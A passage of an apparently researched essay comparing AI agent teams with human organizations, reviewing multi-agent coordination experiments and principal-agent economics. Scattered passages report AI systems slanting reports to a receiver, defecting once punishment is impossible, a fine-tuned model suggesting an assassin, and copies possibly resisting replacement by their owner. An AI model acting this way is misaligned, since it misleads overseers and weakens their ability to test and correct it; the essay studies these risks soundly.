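| Command-line tasks | 34% | Independent, +2% | Centralized, −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
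| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%, but results varied too much for that figure to describe any of the tasks well. They depended most on whether the job divided naturally. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three turns. A centralized team assigned one member to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everybody could already see, and a third to do the only work that was necessary. A financial question about a merger divides much better, because one agent can read the news while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations.

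Kim and colleagues measure overhead in extra turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. A single AI agent took 7.2 turns on average. Independent teams took 58% more, decentralized teams 263% more, centralized teams 285% more, and hybrid teams 515% more. Hybrid teams also had the most trouble with misread messages and conflicting assignments, although they had the most ways to communicate.

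The term "equal budget" needs qualification. Kim and colleagues report the same average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every structure. But hybrid teams succeeded nearly as often as single AI agents, with only a fifth as many successes per token. Both figures can be right only if much of what the teams used, such as their messages, fell outside the matched budget. If so, the comparison favored teams more than the term suggests.

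The same paper also reports that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and that central checking holds this to 4.4. These factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how often teams failed. Single AI agents failed on 53% of tasks, independent teams on 63% and centralized teams on 54%. Working without cross-checks therefore raised the failure rate by a little under a fifth. Central checking brought it back to roughly the single-agent rate, but took almost four times as many turns.

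Teams help less when one AI agent already does well, and this is the most robust pattern in the data. Kim and colleagues put the dividing line at a success rate of around 45%. Above it, a team has fewer failures to correct but much the same overhead. Chance probably exaggerates the pattern, since a lucky score for the single AI agent both raises the baseline and makes the team look worse. The explanation is still sensible, and it implies that teams should become less useful on any fixed set of tasks as models improve, though in practice people also give better models harder tasks.

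### Time is a different matter

Comparing teams and single AI agents that use the same amount of computing gives little information about how long a job takes. Suppose three AI agents each read a third of a company's filings at the same time. They may use as much computing as one AI agent that reads everything, and be right just as often, but finish in a third of the time. Kim and colleagues' table would show no improvement for this team, although a bank with a deadline would have good reason to use it. A team can also be slower if its members have to wait for each other's messages.

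*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) measured how long teams of one to five AI agents took to complete 20 programming subtasks, which the experimenters had divided among the agents in advance. Each team ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). In the most parallel version of the work, 18 subtasks were independent, and in the most serial version, 16 were interdependent. Amdahl's law limits the speedup from five workers to 3.6 times if 90% of the work can run in parallel, and to 1.2 times if only 20% can.

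The teams gained most on the parallel version and almost nothing on the serial one, as the law predicts. Across the team sizes, the typical speedup on the parallel version was about 2.2, significantly below the limit. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the gap, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't fall measurably short of the limit. This suggests that a team of capable models can lose very little time to coordination once somebody has divided the job well.

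Dividing a job among agents also takes work. When the AI agents had to choose their own subtasks, they made conflicting changes, sent more messages and waited for slow teammates. A coordinator can also divide a job badly, as happened in Kim and colleagues' Minecraft team. A machine workforce could probably reuse a good division many times, but new kinds of work would need a new one.

### Do AI agents need managers?

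Experiments on this question seem to contradict each other. In *OrgAgent*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) organized AI agents like a company. A layer of executives planned the work, a drafter and a reviewer (sometimes with a specialist) produced an answer, and a final layer put it into the required form. They compared this with a flat group in which much the same roles shared one discussion.

The hierarchy used 46–79% fewer tokens than the flat group in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets, and it scored higher in seven of them. On a reading test, the model GPT-OSS-120B scored 31 out of 100 as a flat group and 63 as a hierarchy. A single copy scored 27 but used only 425 tokens per question, while the hierarchy used about 3,300 and the flat group 13,000. The test compares each response with a short reference answer and rewards models for recognizing questions that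 have no answer, so part of the hierarchy's advantage may come from neater answers rather than better reasoning.

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion after more than 20,000 runs with eight models. In the best arrangement, AI agents worked in a fixed order, and each could read the earlier agents' finished work, then choose its own role or sit out. Sixteen copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.875 this way, compared with 0.767 when a coordinator assigned the roles, and two other models showed similar gaps.

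In a smaller trial with copies of GPT-4.1-mini, however, the groups with complete freedom did worst. Their members all chose roles at the same moment, before they could talk, and they scored 0.50, partly because several members would pick the same role. Groups that took turns scored 0.72, and groups with a coordinator scored 0.64.

Taking turns also had an advantage unrelated to hierarchy. The sixteenth copy could read 15 finished contributions, while a coordinator's workers all worked at once without seeing each other's results. Those workers would also have finished much sooner, so the experiment compares slow, well-informed work with fast, poorly informed work at least as much as it compares freedom with management. A hierarchy whose workers could read each other's drafts might have closed much of the gap.

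Dochkina also reports that groups can grow from 64 to 256 AI agents without losing quality. This is weak evidence that AI agents avoid the diseconomies of scale in human organizations, because the tasks took only three to five steps and about 45% of the agents in the largest groups chose to do nothing. A useful test of size needs a job that a small group can't finish. Quality also didn't rise with size, so a company running the larger group would pay 4.6 times as much for the same result.

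Wang's and Dochkina's experiments each change several things at once. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) changed only whether a manager could send work back. Two teams each wrote reports on the same 43 laptops, using the same data, five roles and models. One manager could only comment, while the other could order up to two revisions.

Giving the manager the power to insist on changes made the reports slightly worse. A panel of AI models rated their usefulness at 4.62 out of 5, compared with 4.72 for the other team. The team whose manager had this power also used 51.5% more tokens and took 34% longer. Before any revision, its drafts were indistinguishable from the other team's reports. When the manager demanded changes, the writer typically kept 88% of the draft and added hedges such as "may" and "could". Two human raters compared 20 pairs of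 reports and disagreed about which team was better, so the evidence for lower quality is weaker than the evidence for the extra tokens and time.

Agachan and colleagues suggest that managers help when they can check the work and do harm when they can only give opinions. This would explain why hierarchies do well on reading tests, which have right answers. But it can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues' third set of questions, about long stories, also has right answers, and the flat group beat the hierarchy on it with two of the three models.

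A manager's ability may also matter less than expected. On the web-search task, Kim and colleagues compared strong models under a weak coordinator with weak models under a strong one. The teams with strong workers did better in all three model families. This counts slightly against Patel's picture of a firm built around copies of an exceptional chief executive, although directing a few web searches is a much smaller job than running Google.

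### Talking too early

How agents are organized still makes a large difference with recent models. In December 2026, *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 very hard problems from research mathematics. AI agents working independently solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and an organization that worked in phases solved 78%.

The phased organization is meant to counter what Lattimer and colleagues call an idea basin, where AI agents that work together tend to settle on the same line of reasoning and stay with it even if it leads nowhere. The system looks for alternative approaches and has a team check each promising answer. In another test, the same ten AI agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure gained up to 13 percentage points, but which one was better depended on the task.

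The percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 problems. A difference of five problems could be luck, but a difference of ten is much harder to explain that way. In Sun and colleagues' mazes, the copies communicated too little. Each of the two had half the map, so they couldn't do anything useful until they combined their information. Copies looking for a proof, by contrast, are all given the same problem, and they do better working separately until one of them has something worth checking. More communication could hurt them, even if messages took no time or compute and were perfectly clear.

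### Thousands of AI agents

Companies already run much larger teams than those in the experiments, but they rarely publish comparisons with smaller teams. A partial exception is Cursor, which makes tools for programmers. Wilson Lin of Cursor reported in January 2026 that when AI agents of equal status claimed tasks through a shared file, twenty of them completed about as much as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out, and was able to run hundreds at once on the same project.

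In September 2026, OpenAI used AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) reports that there were about 10,000 agents. *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026) reports that they took 88 hours and sent about 2.7 million messages. OpenAI gave groups of agents different problems, moved them to Navier–Stokes as they made progress, and used its Codex system to pass the best ideas between groups. The agents in each group organized themselves.

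Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, had expected that people would have to design organizations of AI agents about as carefully as they design companies. This case changed his mind, and he now thinks that "organizing work is just one more thing AI can learn to do." He sees it as an example of the "bitter lesson", the observation that general learning methods with more computing power tend to beat rules that people write by hand. His ordinary use of Codex gave him the same impression. It started three AI agents when he asked it to brainstorm ideas for an article, and 13 when he sketched three teams in a few sentences.

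The message count shows that the swarm didn't coordinate by having every agent talk to every other. Ten thousand agents have about 50 million possible channels between them. If each message had one recipient, the swarm used less than 6% of those channels, and each agent sent about three messages an hour. A message to a whole group would use more channels. Dividing agents into groups and passing only selected ideas between them follows Simon's idea of a nearly decomposable system, and large companies try to do the same.

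Mollick is right that the models needed very little instruction, but that doesn't show they coordinated efficiently. If all 10,000 ran the whole time, they used about 100 years of working time. Without a smaller swarm for comparison, there is no way to tell how much of that effort was duplicated, or whether 1,000 AI agents would have succeeded too. Proofs also suit a large team, because one success makes up for thousands of failed attempts, and the failed attempts don't have to fit together. In a car company, the engine, the switch and the airbag all have to work, both separately and together.

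Lattimer and colleagues' results also suggest that design still matters. A structure that people planned, partly from research on human management, solved more than twice as many problems as independent copies of a strong current model. The study did not compare it with a swarm that could choose its own structure, so the result doesn't refute Mollick. Models may well learn to set up phased organizations. But they would then be adopting a good organization, which still has to spend effort on planning and checking.

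### How much will better models fix?

Better models will probably remove most of the plain mistakes, such as inventing a wall or forgetting to ask a question, since these aren't inherent in divided work. Adding four rules already recovers more than a third of the loss. GPT-5's loss of 6% is small enough that many companies would accept it in exchange for speed.

Small losses can still matter in a large organization, and Sun and colleagues tested only pairs. Suppose a machine workforce combines 1,024 pieces of work two at a time, in ten rounds, and loses 6% of the value in each round. It would keep 0.94¹⁰, or 54%, of the value. If it lost only 1% per round, it would keep 90%. The losses compound like Williamson's control loss, unless workers repair the pieces between rounds. A model that is good enough for a team of two may therefore be far from good enough for a team of a thousand.

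Other losses should shrink but not disappear. Two copies still have to receive and read each other's half of the maze, however well they converse. Better conversation also can't raise the 1.2-fold limit on the speedup from using five workers when their subtasks mostly depend on each other.

The largest effect may be that companies need to divide fewer jobs. A financial question that called for three AI agents in 2025 may need only one when models are better, and a single agent has no coordination loss. Coordination losses would then occur mainly in jobs that are too large or too urgent for one agent. Designing a car is probably such a job, but no experiment so far has tested anything close to it. The controlled comparisons mostly use tasks that one agent can at least attempt alone, because otherwise there would be nothing to compare the team with.

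## Conflicting aims among human staff

The losses in the last three sections would occur even if every worker fully shared the organization's aims. Employees also want things for themselves, such as higher pay, an easier week or a bigger budget for their own department. *Why Organizations Fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2016) makes the same distinction, dividing failures into incentive problems and problems of bounded rationality.

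Conflicting aims are hard to separate in practice from the difficulty of getting good data. The economist Bengt Holmström began his career as a planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. Headquarters wanted data from the factories for a mathematical model that would help divide investment money among them. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalls that the factories wanted to know which numbers would get them the money for their own plans. But he thought good data would have been very hard to get even if the factories had had the best of intentions, because its quality varied and factories that depended on each other disagreed about it. He recommended giving up on the model.

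Economists have modeled at least four ways conflicting aims cost an organization money. People free-ride on their colleagues, slant their reports, lobby their superiors, and neglect work that earns no reward.

### Sharing what a team produces

Suppose two partners run a repair shop and split its income equally. Each hour either partner works brings in $40. Work becomes more tiring as the day goes on, so after h hours a partner would want $5 × h to work another hour. Together they do best if each works eight hours, because after that a partner would want at least $40 for another hour, which is all it would bring in. But a partner keeps only $20 of each extra $40, so each goes home after four hours.

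| | Hours each | Income | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the pair | 8 | $640 | $320 | $320 |
| What they choose under an equal split | 4 | $320 | $80 | $240 |

The partners lose a quarter of the possible gain. If there were ten partners, each would work 48 minutes and the group would lose 81% of the possible gain.

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no other way of dividing the whole income solves this if the partners can observe only the total. Border (2004), in notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, gives the intuition with an example. A partner who leaves slightly early costs the shop $1 and saves about $1 worth of effort. To prevent this, that partner's pay has to fall by at least $1. Since nobody can tell who left early, each partner's pay has to fall by at least $1, but there is only $1 less to share out.

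An outside owner can solve the problem by not always paying out all the income. The owner could pay each worker $200 if the day's income reaches $640 and nothing if it doesn't. Eight hours of work costs a worker $160 in effort, so it is worth doing as long as the other worker does the same. Holmström concluded that firms with some separation between owners and workers have an advantage over partnerships. But the scheme is fragile, because one unlucky day would cost both workers that day's pay, and the owner would be $399 better off if they earned $639 than if they reached the target.

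The argument assumes that effort is unpleasant, that colleagues can't see it, and that people care only about their own pay and effort. The first assumption matters most. A worker who didn't mind effort at all would keep going for any share of the income, however small. (The students who pulled less hard on a rope when they thought they had partners evidently did mind.)

Whole divisions can free-ride too. In one of Garicano and Rayo's models, two restaurants in a chain can keep their own menus or adopt a common one, which works only if both adopt it. If the common menu is worth 1.5 and the separate menus are worth 0.8 and 0.2, the chain would gain 0.5 by switching, but the first restaurant would refuse because its half of the 1.5 is only 0.75. Headquarters could impose the common menu, but it doesn't know what the separate ones are worth. If each is equally likely to be worth anything from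 0 to 1, imposing the common menu is better on average than letting the restaurants choose only when the common menu is worth more than about 1.24.

Sears, the American department store, reorganized to give its business units more independence and stronger incentives. According to former executives in a press account that Garicano and Rayo quote, the clothing division then cut its staff because it knew that salespeople from other departments would do the work instead.

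### Reports from people who want something

Headquarters could ask each restaurant what its menu is worth, but a restaurant that wants to keep its menu has a reason to exaggerate. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of this problem. Suppose a division head knows how much money a project should get. Headquarters knows only that the right amount is between $0 and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. Headquarters wants to grant the right amount, while the division head wants $5 million more than that. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the grant and the amount it wants. The division head can name any figure, nobody can check it, and headquarters knows about the bias.

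If headquarters believed every figure, the division head would add $5 million to each. If headquarters then subtracted $5 million, the division head would add $10 million, and so on. Exact figures therefore can't be trusted. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, the division head at most reveals which of a few ranges the right amount falls in. With these numbers, there can be three ranges:

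| Right amount | What headquarters grants |
|---|---|
| $0 to $13 million | $7 million |
| $13 million to $47 million | $30 million |
| $47 million to $100 million | $73 million |

These broad reports are believable because exaggerating would bring division heads more money than they want. If the project should get $40 million, the division head wants $45 million. An honest report brings $30 million, which is $15 million less than the division head wants, but claiming the top range would bring $73 million, which is $28 million more.

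A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows where the boundaries have to be. Let the right amount run from 0 to 1, and call the bias b. At each boundary, the division head has to be indifferent between the grants on either side, which makes every range 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the first has length L, their lengths add up to

NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

L must be positive, so the number of distinguishable messages is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. A bias of 0.01 allows seven messages and a bias of 0.05 allows three. At 0.25 only one message is possible, so headquarters learns nothing.

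The bias hurts headquarters much more through lost information than through overspending. In the example with three ranges, the grants are right on average but typically miss by about $12.6 million. If headquarters let the division head decide, every project would get exactly $5 million too much, a smaller error. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds more generally that a superior should delegate to a better-informed subordinate unless their conflict is large relative to the superior's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the superior worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

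When an organization delegates decisions to several divisions, those decisions may not fit together. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) studies two divisions that each want a product suited to local customers but would save money by making their products similar. Each manager cares more about their own division's profits, while headquarters cares about both divisions, so the managers always tell headquarters more than they tell each other.

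If divisions are similar and their managers' interests are close enough, decentralization works better than central control, however important coordination is. As coordination becomes more important, headquarters imposes more of a compromise regardless of what managers report, so they exaggerate more. Managers who make their own decisions instead listen to each other more closely as a mismatch between those decisions does more harm. Alonso and colleagues cite GM, where Alfred Sloan set up a technical committee in 1923 so that engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas while division managers kept their authority. Such committees don't always work, as the ignition-switch case shows.

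Banks provide good field evidence that motives distort reports. Garicano and Rayo describe a 2010 study in which Hertzberg and colleagues examined how credit officers rated their clients. The ratings were more inflated and less predictive when officers were keeping a client than when they were about to hand the client to a colleague. The officers' skill presumably didn't change as the handover approached, so motives are the more likely explanation. An officer about to be replaced has less reason to protect the relationship, and a successor may soon expose an inflated rating. Rotating staff should therefore make reports more honest, but it also loses some of what an officer has learned about a client.

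These problems depend on information that nobody can verify. If subordinates can withhold facts but can't falsify them, even a large conflict of interest may do no harm. Those with the best news reveal it, those with the next-best news follow to avoid looking worse, and eventually anyone who stays silent is assumed to have bad news. At JPMorgan in 2012, traders hid losses for months by recording their positions at the most favorable prices of the day. A system that recorded prices automatically would have made this much harder.

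A boss may prefer not to have information, even if it is verifiable. Garicano and Rayo model a boss whom courts or shareholders will punish for continuing a project after a warning, but not for failing to ask. Suppose the news about a project is good with probability 60%, bad with probability 30% and hopeless with probability 10%, and the project's chance of success is 90% if the news is good, 40% if it is bad and zero if it is hopeless. If success is worth 4 to the boss and cancellation is worth 1, going ahead without asking is worth 2.64 on average. A boss who asks has to cancel unless the news is good, so asking is worth only 2.56 on average. If success were worth 3 instead of 4, asking would be the better choice. Strong rewards for success can therefore make managers avoid information, even when their subordinates are willing to provide it.

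### Lobbying inside the firm

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied what they called influence activities, the effort people put into swaying decisions in their own favor. This can include flattery, meetings with the boss and slides that make a rival's project look bad. According to Alonso and colleagues' summary of this work, centralization encourages such effort, which is pure waste in Milgrom's version.

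Suppose two equally good managers want the same promotion, and each values it at 200 hours of work. Their boss is open to persuasion, and each manager's chance of winning equals that manager's share of the total time they spend lobbying. In equilibrium, each spends 50 hours, because one more hour would raise the chance of winning by about half a percentage point, which is worth about one hour. The company loses 100 hours of work, although a coin toss would have produced an equally good choice. With ten equally good candidates, it would lose 180 hours.

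Milgrom and Roberts argued that firms can reduce this waste by limiting managers' discretion. If the company always promotes the person who has been there longest, neither candidate has anything to lobby for. Even if the rule picks the wrong person, and the boss's choice would have been better by the equivalent of 60 hours, the company still comes out 40 hours ahead. But an outsider who looked at that one promotion would see only that the company had passed over the better candidate for no apparent reason.

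We can't tell from the theory how many rigid rules have this justification. Some remain because nobody has reconsidered them, or because the people they favor defend them. Lobbying time is also hard to measure, since few employees would enter it on a timesheet and much of it looks like ordinary work. A presentation to the boss, for example, may contain useful information as well as self-promotion. The case for influence costs therefore rests more on theory than the case for distorted reports does.

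The model applies only when a decision benefits some employees more than others and employees can sway whoever makes it. The benefit doesn't have to be personal. A research team that believes in its project might lobby for a budget as hard as a manager who wants a larger office.

### Rewards for what can be measured

A firm that can't trust what people tell it may pay for results instead. But it can rarely measure everything it wants, so it uses a proxy measure, such as sales or test scores. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the firm can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill students in basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

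Holmström and Milgrom allow that a worker may enjoy work up to a limit, say 40 hours a week, and be willing to divide those hours as the employer asks. A bonus for measured work can then leave the employer worse off, even though the employee works harder. If the value produced is the number of hours on measured work times the number of hours on unmeasured work, a worker on a fixed salary might spend 20 hours on each and produce 400. With the bonus, the worker might put in 45 hours, all on measured work, and produce nothing of value.

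Most jobs are less extreme, and some bonus is then worthwhile. For a task that the firm can measure exactly, Holmström and Milgrom's result reduces to

best bonus per hour = B₁ − kB₂,

where B₁ is the value of another hour of measured work, B₂ is the value of another hour of unmeasured work, and k is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is 6. If B₂ is 20, it is zero, even though the firm can measure the first task perfectly. A noisy measure makes a bonus less attractive still, because people dislike having their pay depend on luck.

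The model helps explain why most employees receive fixed pay. It also offers another explanation for office rules, since a firm that can't reward unmeasured work can at least forbid the activities that compete with it.

Field evidence on sales staff fits the theory. Holmström and Milgrom cite research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein on the electronics industry, where many firms used their own salespeople in some districts and independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was managers' difficulty in measuring individual sales. One would expect this if independent representatives, who live off commissions, neglect work that earns none. The comparison controls for some differences between firms because the same firm often used both arrangements, but the arrangements were not assigned at random.

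Some people go beyond shifting their attention and cheat. Wells Fargo, an American bank, rewarded branch managers for selling more products and measured their results daily. As targets rose, some opened accounts for customers without telling them. According to Holmström, the fake accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, an investigation of 56 schools found that 44 had cheated on a 2009 test, and it implicated 178 teachers and principals in correcting students' answers. Both cases show how far people may go under pressure, but not how much harm the average bonus scheme does, because schemes that work well are rarely investigated.

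A proxy can also fail without neglect or fraud. In a model that Garicano and Rayo adapt, a manager gets a bonus for reaching a profit target and can choose how risky the business is, but can't raise its average profit. Suppose the average is $100 million, the target is $110 million and the worst possible result is a loss of $900 million. The manager's best chance of a bonus is a gamble that reaches the target 99% of the time and otherwise loses $900 million. The firm will probably see years of steady, above-average profits before the loss. Garicano and Rayo see this pattern in AIG, an insurer that sold protection against bond defaults. Its regulator took 14 years without losses on these contracts as a sign of safety, shortly before the contracts brought the company down in the financial crisis.

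### Which assumptions are about people

Replacing human staff would affect the four losses differently, because only some of their assumptions concern human nature:

| Loss | Depends on human traits | Applies to any delegate with different aims |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Dislike of effort | Nobody can see who did what |
| Distorted reports | None | The sender wants a different decision, and nobody can check the report |
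| Lobbying | Desire for status, pay and promotion | The decision affects something the lobbyist wants, and the decision-maker can be swayed |
| Rewarded proxies | Dislike of effort and risk, which affects how large a bonus should be | The worker pursues the measure instead of the purpose behind it |

Of the four, free-riding therefore depends most on human traits, though a worker that didn't dislike effort might still hold back if it had another use for its time. Distorted reports depend on them least. Crawford and Sobel's model includes a bias but no effort, career or status, and a company can create that bias by how it assigns work. If it tells one manager to maximize profits in Europe and another to maximize them in Asia, each has a reason to slant reports to headquarters, whether the managers are people or machines.

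A manager may also gamble to reach a profit target without being lazy or afraid of risk. Career moves make the problem worse. BP's refinery managers typically stayed in a job for less than two years, so they had little chance of benefiting from spending on long-term safety. Performance pay would be unnecessary if workers and employers shared an objective, as team theory assumes, but whether AI models would share an employer's objective is a separate question.

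In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) replaced Crawford and Sobel's biased sender with a simple algorithm that learned by trial and error which messages led to decisions closer to its goal. The receiver always knew how the algorithm was currently using its messages and responded as well as possible. The algorithm kept inflating its reports, the receiver kept adjusting, and the meaning of the messages never settled.

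Even so, both sides did better in the simulations than in the best equilibrium that Crawford and Sobel's theory allows. The algorithm sent the same message for all high values, but at any moment its messages almost fully revealed lower values. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that an informative way of communicating won't survive training unless it is an equilibrium. No particular code survived in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, but the short-lived codes that followed one another still carried a lot of information.

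That result may not hold for more capable machines. The algorithm adjusted its message for each value separately, without accounting for how the change would affect the receiver's reading of its other messages. A sender that could predict the receiver's reaction might exaggerate more skillfully, which would give the receiver good reason to trust it less.

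## Whether machine workers would share one aim

If every manager wanted the same thing, a company could believe their reports and would not need bonuses to steer them. Patel expects this to happen if the managers are copies of one AI model. Copies have the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Patel argues that workers with the same weights have the same aims and therefore no motive to mislead each other, so there is no principal-agent problem among them.

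A company can give all its machine workers the same weights by running only one model. It might not want to, because small models do easy work more cheaply and extra training for a particular job changes the weights. The larger doubts are whether the same weights produce the same aims, and whether any shared aims would match those of the company's owners.

### Loyal copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, made the argument about brain emulations, meaning software that imitates a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. An employer could save an emulation when it was rested and loyal, then start any number of copies from that state. The copies would all begin with the same motives. The employer could also put some copies through psychological tests and staged situations, and rely on the results for the others.

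Shulman expected copies to have different experiences, which might change their values. The remedy was to delete each copy after a limited time and replace it with a fresh one from the same saved state. Only emulations that put the group's aims ahead of their own survival would accept this, and Shulman called a group of them a superorganism. Even a selfish emulation might have a reason to create a superorganism. Suppose A cares only about its own future selves and is about to become two copies, B and C. A cares about both equally, so it has a reason to train them to care about each other as much as about themselves.

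The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that shared values would cost more and achieve less than Shulman expected. Copies that have adapted to different jobs may be hard to merge into one mind, so a company that always restarts from a single version would get workers who are good on average but worse at each job than a specialist. If the company lets them keep adapting, their values may drift apart along with their skills, and finding and correcting the drift could be expensive. Hanson also pointed out that workers with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly. The two sales offices that shared a factory are an example. He argued that contracts and property rights would bring most of the same benefits more cheaply.

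*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy of emulations in which all the copies of one person form a clan. Clan members trust each other more than identical twins do today, and they put less effort into gaming their evaluations because the clan has a reputation with employers to protect. But clans compete with each other. Hanson expects clan nepotism to be a worse problem than family nepotism is now, and thinks that shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of firms, with high lobbying costs. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib that robot-like emulations would identify mainly with their owners' interests.

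Today's AI models already meet one of Shulman's conditions. A copy usually starts a task with an empty context and stops when the task ends, so its aims have little time to drift. A company that wanted a machine manager to remember a supplier for years would give up part of this advantage. If GM's investigators had been machines restarted every evening, they would have forgotten the trooper's report unless one of them had written it down, and such notes can pass on priorities as well as facts.

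### Same weights, different aims

An AI model's weights determine how it responds to an input, and each copy in a company would get different inputs. *The Pando Problem* gives the example of a sneaky character called Fraud, which could run on the same weights as the helpful character Claude.

Even two copies of one model with the same character can work toward different ends. Two lawyers may have the same training and views about justice, yet argue opposite sides of a case because different clients hired them. The copies would be in this position if one bought parts for a company and the other sold them for the supplier.

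| What two copies have in common | Example | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Both run on the same model | Character and instructions |
| Values | Both consider fraud wrong | What each is trying to achieve |
| Objective in their roles | Both try to raise the whole company's profit | What each knows and believes |

Two copies can even have identically worded aims and want different things. If each has the aim "my task succeeds", "my" refers to a different task for each copy. Suppose a test track has one free week left, which is worth $5 million to the switch project and $8 million to the airbag project. If each team's manager aims for the success of its own part, both will want the week and have a reason to exaggerate its value. If both managers aim for the success of the car, they will agree to give the week to the airbag team as soon as they have compared figures.

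The prisoner's dilemma shows how much identical players can lose this way. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on a version in which two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so two copies that each maximize their own points get 1 each. Two copies that maximize their combined points would cooperate and get 3 each.

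Affonso found that cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Differences in opponents may explain part of this range, since the strongest models played only against fixed strategies, while the smaller ones also played against each other and themselves. But GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2% of the time even right after its opponent cooperated, so hostile opponents can't explain its low rate. Two copies of it would presumably defect against each other in almost every round, even though they have the same weights and disposition.

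Telling a model that it is playing against itself does not reliably make it more cooperative. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models repeatedly chose how much to contribute to a common pot. When instructed to pursue the common good, most contributed less if told they were playing against themselves, but when instructed to be selfish, most contributed more. The differences were at most four points, and Llama 4 did not fit this pattern.

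Machines can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even if each cares only about its own points. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe work on players that can read each other's source code. Both could run a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against any other program. A player that switched to another program would get at most 1 point instead of 3. However, two machine managers with different instructions aren't exact copies, so they would need a looser test of similarity, which is easier to exploit.

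A company could also tell every copy to serve the whole company. But an engineer can't work out from "raise GM's profits" how stiff an ignition switch should be, so somebody has to turn that goal into local targets for cost, weight and strength. These targets cause no conflict if workers drop any that stop serving the company. People find that hard when their bonus depends on the target. Machine workers would have no bonus to lose, so they might find it easier, unless their training had taught them to complete whatever task they were given.

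Whether machine workers share an aim may also depend on what each one regards as itself. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas et al., 2026) lists several possibilities for an AI model, including a single conversation, a character, the weights, or all the copies running at once. Douglas and colleagues found that telling a model which of these it was could change its behavior as much as giving it different goals. Copies that identified with the whole workforce would have less reason to compete with each other, but they might also have more reason to resist if the owner decided to replace the model.

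### Agreement with the owner

Even if all these problems were solved and every copy had the same aim for the company as a whole, that aim would still have to be the right one. In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared training AI systems to writing an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover everything that could happen. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation or describe it precisely enough. A developer who rewards models for certain results has the same difficulty. As Hadfield and Koh put it, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

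If GM had offered a purchasing manager a bonus for cheaper switches, the contract would not have needed to say that the car must keep running, because any employee would have understood that. People fill the gaps in contracts with shared norms, and expecting to work together again gives them a reason to do so sensibly. A machine that had learned only from the price of switches would have no such background. AI models learn a great deal about human norms from their training text, so they start with much more than the reward. But developers can't be sure how further training will affect what a model has learned. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. When a user later described trouble with a spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin.

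Hadfield and Koh accept that designers might be able to remove the motive to shirk, since a machine need not dislike work. But they think the difficulty of telling what a machine is aiming at could offset this advantage by making the machine harder to control than a lazy employee. They also note that copies of the same machine are likely to make correlated mistakes.

Correlation matters for aims as much as for facts. Suppose a company has 100 managers, and each wants to spend about 10% too much or too little on safety. If their biases are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the company's total spending is typically wrong by only 1%. If the managers are copies with the same 10% bias, the total is wrong by 10%. The copies also wouldn't disagree with each other, so the owner would see no disputes that might reveal the problem.

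On the other hand, a shared bias is easier to correct once somebody has found it. An owner can change all 100 managers by retraining one model, while 100 people would each need persuading. Testing one model also costs less than testing 100 people, but the tests have to include the situations that matter. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half of the time in the ninth round but never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer punish it. An employer who had tested it only on the first nine rounds would have missed this change.

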